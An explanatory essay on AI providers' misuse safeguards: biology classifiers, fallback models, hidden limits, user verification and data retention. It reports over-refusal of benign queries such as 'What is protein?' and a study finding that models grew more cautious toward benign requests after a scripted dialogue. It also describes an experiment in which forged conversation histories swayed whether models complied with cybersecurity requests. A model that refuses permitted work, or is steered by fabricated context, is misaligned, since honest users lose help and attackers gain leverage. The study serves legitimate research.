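Anthropic used a much wider margin for biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its tests had indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and legitimate research can look much like weapons work. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and researchers developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

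A classifier that blocks a whole subject only has to recognize the subject, so it is easier to build than one that has to judge danger. Anthropic says waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

The false alarms included very simple questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model the day after launch, though Fable was answering it normally by the time the article appeared. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

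On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. The team had consulted experts, rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained it on new data. In the company's tests, the new version switched biology-related requests to a weaker model about 85% less often. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

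Most of the launch blocks therefore did not involve dual-use requests. Better training can teach a classifier to tell a question about a blood test from a request to design a virus. The scientist designing a molecule gained little, because a criminal could send the same request.

The announcement gives no detection rates for the old and new classifiers. Anthropic says only that the new one still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. The 85% figure therefore shows how much more convenient the change was for users, but not whether it let more attacks through.

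### A weaker model answers instead

When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a less capable model usually answers it, which Anthropic calls a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the version released in November 2026, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, while flagged requests about biology or a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced AI models go to Claude Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning get no answer, even from a fallback model.

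The user sees a notice and the name of the model that answered, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Anthropic warns that switching back may trigger another fallback if the flagged request is still in the conversation. Programmers who use the API, the interface through which software calls the model, receive only a refusal unless they set up fallbacks themselves.

A fallback provides no new evidence about the user, but it changes the cost of each error. Write u for the value of the strong model's answer to an honest user and h for the harm an attacker could do with it. Write u′ and h′ for the same quantities with the weaker model. By the threshold rule for base rates, a fallback is better than an answer from the strong model when

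LR > (1 − π)/π × (u − u′)/(h − h′)

For an outright refusal, u′ and h′ are both zero. In the earlier example with 1 harmful request in 100,000, the threshold for refusal was a likelihood ratio of 100. Suppose the weaker model's answer is worth 80% as much to honest users and allows 10% as much harm. The operator should use the fallback for any request with a ratio above about 22. Honest users lose less from each false alarm, so the operator can use a wider margin.

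The weaker model needs checks too. With the same numbers, its answer does more expected harm than good once the likelihood ratio exceeds about 800, and the operator should then refuse outright. Anthropic's Opus models have their own classifiers for this purpose.

The arrangement works only if the weaker model cannot do much of the harm. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Newer models may not be weak enough. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 has its own fallback for requests such as writing exploits, but not for biology, where Anthropic considers it less dangerous than Fable 5. Opus 5's need for a fallback on exploits is probably why Fable's flagged cybersecurity requests still go to the older Opus 4.8.

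As the main model improves, its answers get further ahead of an old fallback model's, so honest users lose more from each false alarm. A fallback also does not stop an attacker who needs the strong model only for the harmless parts of a project, as in the attacks that combine models from different companies.

### Bounded answers and hidden limits

An operator can also have the main model give a bounded answer, which helps with a task but withholds the operational details. Everyone gets the same answer, so the model doesn't have to determine who is asking. For example, it might explain how a website limits repeated login attempts and how to test that limit safely, but not how to get around it. This can suit a student better than a refusal, but it doesn't help a penetration tester whose client wants to know whether the limit can be bypassed.

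Anthropic briefly used a hidden form of this limit. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards made the model less effective at work related to cutting-edge AI development, and users got no notice. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were angry when they found the policy in the model's 319-page safety document. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Anthropic apologized the day after the launch and made the limit a visible fallback.

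thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the company's explanation. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so developers need time to make it robust. A hidden one could be narrower, with very few false positives, and Anthropic could release it sooner.

That is an advantage, because an attacker who cannot tell a block from a poor answer learns little from a failed attempt. But an honest user who cannot tell the difference will not know to rephrase the question, appeal or try another tool, and may rely on a deliberately poor answer. A visible fallback avoids this, though Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the classifiers.

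Anthropic also makes probing more expensive by charging for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, including those flagged for biology. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at this stage. It limits the charge to the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, which reduces how often honest users pay for requests blocked by mistake.

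### Context that anyone can supply

Users often explain why they want an answer. An explanation is evidence of good intent only if honest users give it more often than attackers do, and attackers can start giving it more often once a system rewards it. Suppose 40% of security professionals and 10% of attackers say they have a client's permission. This claim then cuts the odds that a request is harmful to a quarter of what they were. If the operator relaxes its filter for anyone who makes the claim, attackers will learn to make it every time. The claim is then 2.5 times as common among attackers as among professionals, which makes it weak evidence of harm.

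A user's stated purpose proves little. On a public security forum, one user claimed to be testing their own website and asked how to make login attempts appear to come from many places. Three experts classified the question as high-risk and decided that a model should refuse it, although the user may well have been telling the truth.

The question is one of 150 that *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used to test how conversation history affects answers to cybersecurity requests. A third were benign, a third ambiguous and a third high-risk. The researchers sent them to eight models and recorded whether each model refused, gave a bounded answer or fully complied, or whether the provider blocked the request before the model could answer. On high-risk requests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stood out for provider blocks and GPT-5.6 Luna, also from OpenAI, for bounded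 answers, a difference that a refusal rate alone would not show.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues put a forged history before each of the 50 ambiguous requests. The history contained an earlier copy of the request and two identical replies, supposedly from the model, that either accepted or refused it. In another, they put 75 requests from all three groups into a dialogue that moved from explanation to a limited demonstration and then asked for another version. One form of this dialogue ended with a report that the last attempt had failed.

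| Requests | History before the final request | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ambiguous | None | 301 of 400 (75.3%) |
| 50 ambiguous | Forged refusals | 231 of 400 (57.8%) |
| 50 ambiguous | Forged acceptances | 324 of 400 (81.0%) |
| 75 of all kinds | None | 445 of 600 (74.2%) |
| 75 of all kinds | Step-by-step dialogue | 343 of 600 (57.2%) |
| 75 of all kinds | Step-by-step dialogue, ending in failure | 362 of 600 (60.3%) |

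Compliance was 23 points higher after forged acceptances than after forged refusals, although the final request was the same and the forged replies contained no evidence about the user. In a smaller test with 20 requests, the models complied in 67 of 160 cases after refusals, 108 after acceptances of unrelated tasks and 123 after acceptances of related ones.

An attacker who forged acceptances gained less than six points over asking directly, and the gain varied when the researchers repeated the test. Forged refusals had a larger effect, lowering compliance by 17.5 points. An honest professional may therefore have more trouble getting an ambiguous question answered after one mistaken refusal. Clearly benign requests were hardly affected, with 397 of 400 still getting full answers after forged refusals.

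Compliance dropped after the step-by-step dialogue, whereas in DecompBench, splitting tasks into parts made agents far more likely to complete them. The DecompBench researchers cleared the history between parts, but Yang and colleagues left the original request in the conversation. Of the replies that changed from full compliance to refusal, 54% mentioned the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant. The models may have become more cautious because the conversation showed how the requests fitted together. Some of this caution was misplaced, since compliance with benign requests also fell, from 199 of 200 to 180.

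The experiments used scripted histories and questions from one English-language forum. Nobody checked whether the answers would have worked or measured how often honest users and attackers make the same claim about their purpose. The experiments do show that models respond to context that users can easily make up.

Operators can make some forgeries harder. API users normally send the conversation's history with each new request, so they can rewrite the model's earlier replies. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier context while keeping the record of the model's reasoning. Anthropic did this to prevent rivals from copying the model, and the change does not show whether a user's own story is true.

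### Checking who the user is

An operator usually knows little about the people behind its accounts. The June export controls required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

Verifying users gives an operator evidence that the conversation cannot provide. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who ask about exploits is an attacker, and 90% of honest applicants and 1% of attackers pass a check of identity and employment. If everyone applied, only about 1 in 90,000 of those who passed would be an attacker. An operator could then answer a question from a verified user and block the same question from everyone else, which no threshold on the text can do. The example assumes that attackers find the check hard to pass, but someone with a real job in security and bad intentions would pass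 it easily.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the main example. The company's public models block most cybersecurity work, but professionals can apply for models with fewer blocks. The program has had three tiers since October 6, 2026. According to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the changes, the Defense tier covers work such as investigating break-ins and analyzing malware, the Red Team tier adds penetration testing, and there is also a Specialized tier. Higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter identity checks and security requirements.

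A separate Life Sciences Verification Program offers biologists a version of Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research. Other safeguards stay in place, so the program does not also let biologists write exploits.

OpenAI also offers vetted customers a less restricted service for biology. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for legitimate researchers. The OpenAI cascade that Cunningham and colleagues cite also screens for biology as a topic, much as Fable 5's launch classifier did, but it uses the topic only to select exchanges for closer review, not to withhold answers.

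### Who gets left out

Verification is easier for people who work for recognized institutions. Anthropic's Red Team tier accepts only organizations, so a freelance penetration tester cannot apply alone. At first, only a set of US organizations could use Mythos 5.1. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* argues that approval requirements and high prices widen the divide "between haves and have-nots in cybersecurity". The people left out may include the only person defending a small hospital's network.

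Individuals can apply for the Defense tier, and the process can be quick. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026), who writes a private technology blog, describes a session with Opus 5.5 in which a classifier flagged the work as cybersecurity and Opus 4.8 took over. Van de Meer went through the verification process the same day.

An operator can also run a strong model on people's behalf instead of giving them access to it. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free, regular security scans by its strongest models, along with a program for defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. A volunteer who maintains an open-source project can use the scans to learn about its flaws without proving a professional identity.

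These replies are convincing for people who defend systems, but less so for independent researchers who need to write and test exploits, because those researchers have to join an organization or use a weaker model. Biologists outside recognized institutions face a similar problem, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations, rather than individuals, to apply for Mythos.

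### Resold accounts and later review

Verification also loses its value if someone else is using the verified person's account. In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had found attackers using illicitly resold access to AI models. A verified account, which has fewer blocks, would be worth more to a buyer, though the finding does not show that anyone has sold one.

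Anthropic is requiring Defense tier users to adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys by December 15, 2026. An API key is a string of characters that works for anyone who copies it, so a thief can use it and a dishonest customer can sell it. Stronger logins make theft much harder, but they do less to stop a customer from selling access by signing in normally and passing along a buyer's requests.

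Reviewing a verified account later can help show whether someone else has bought access to it, because the buyer's activity may not match the work the verified customer described. Reviewers can also use evidence that did not exist when the model answered. If a user asks about a flaw in a company's software and later asks how to use stolen files for extortion, the second question makes the first more suspicious.

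Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention by default for all traffic on Fable and Mythos models, partly to detect attacks that span many requests. It says it logs all human access to the data, does not train models on it, and deletes almost all of it after 30 days. An attacker who spreads a project over several months may therefore finish after most of the earlier data has been deleted.

Participants in the Cyber Verification Program must also accept data retention. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for unfiltered models. Penetration testers may be uncomfortable with this because their conversations may describe unfixed weaknesses in their clients' systems.

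Anthropic has developed an alternative for businesses that cannot accept this. Under its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, automated monitoring still runs, but the data stays on cloud infrastructure the customer controls, and the customer's own staff do any human review by default. A bank could use this to investigate a rogue employee without showing its records to an outside company. The protection is weaker when the customer is misusing the model, because the people who review a warning may be the ones who caused it.
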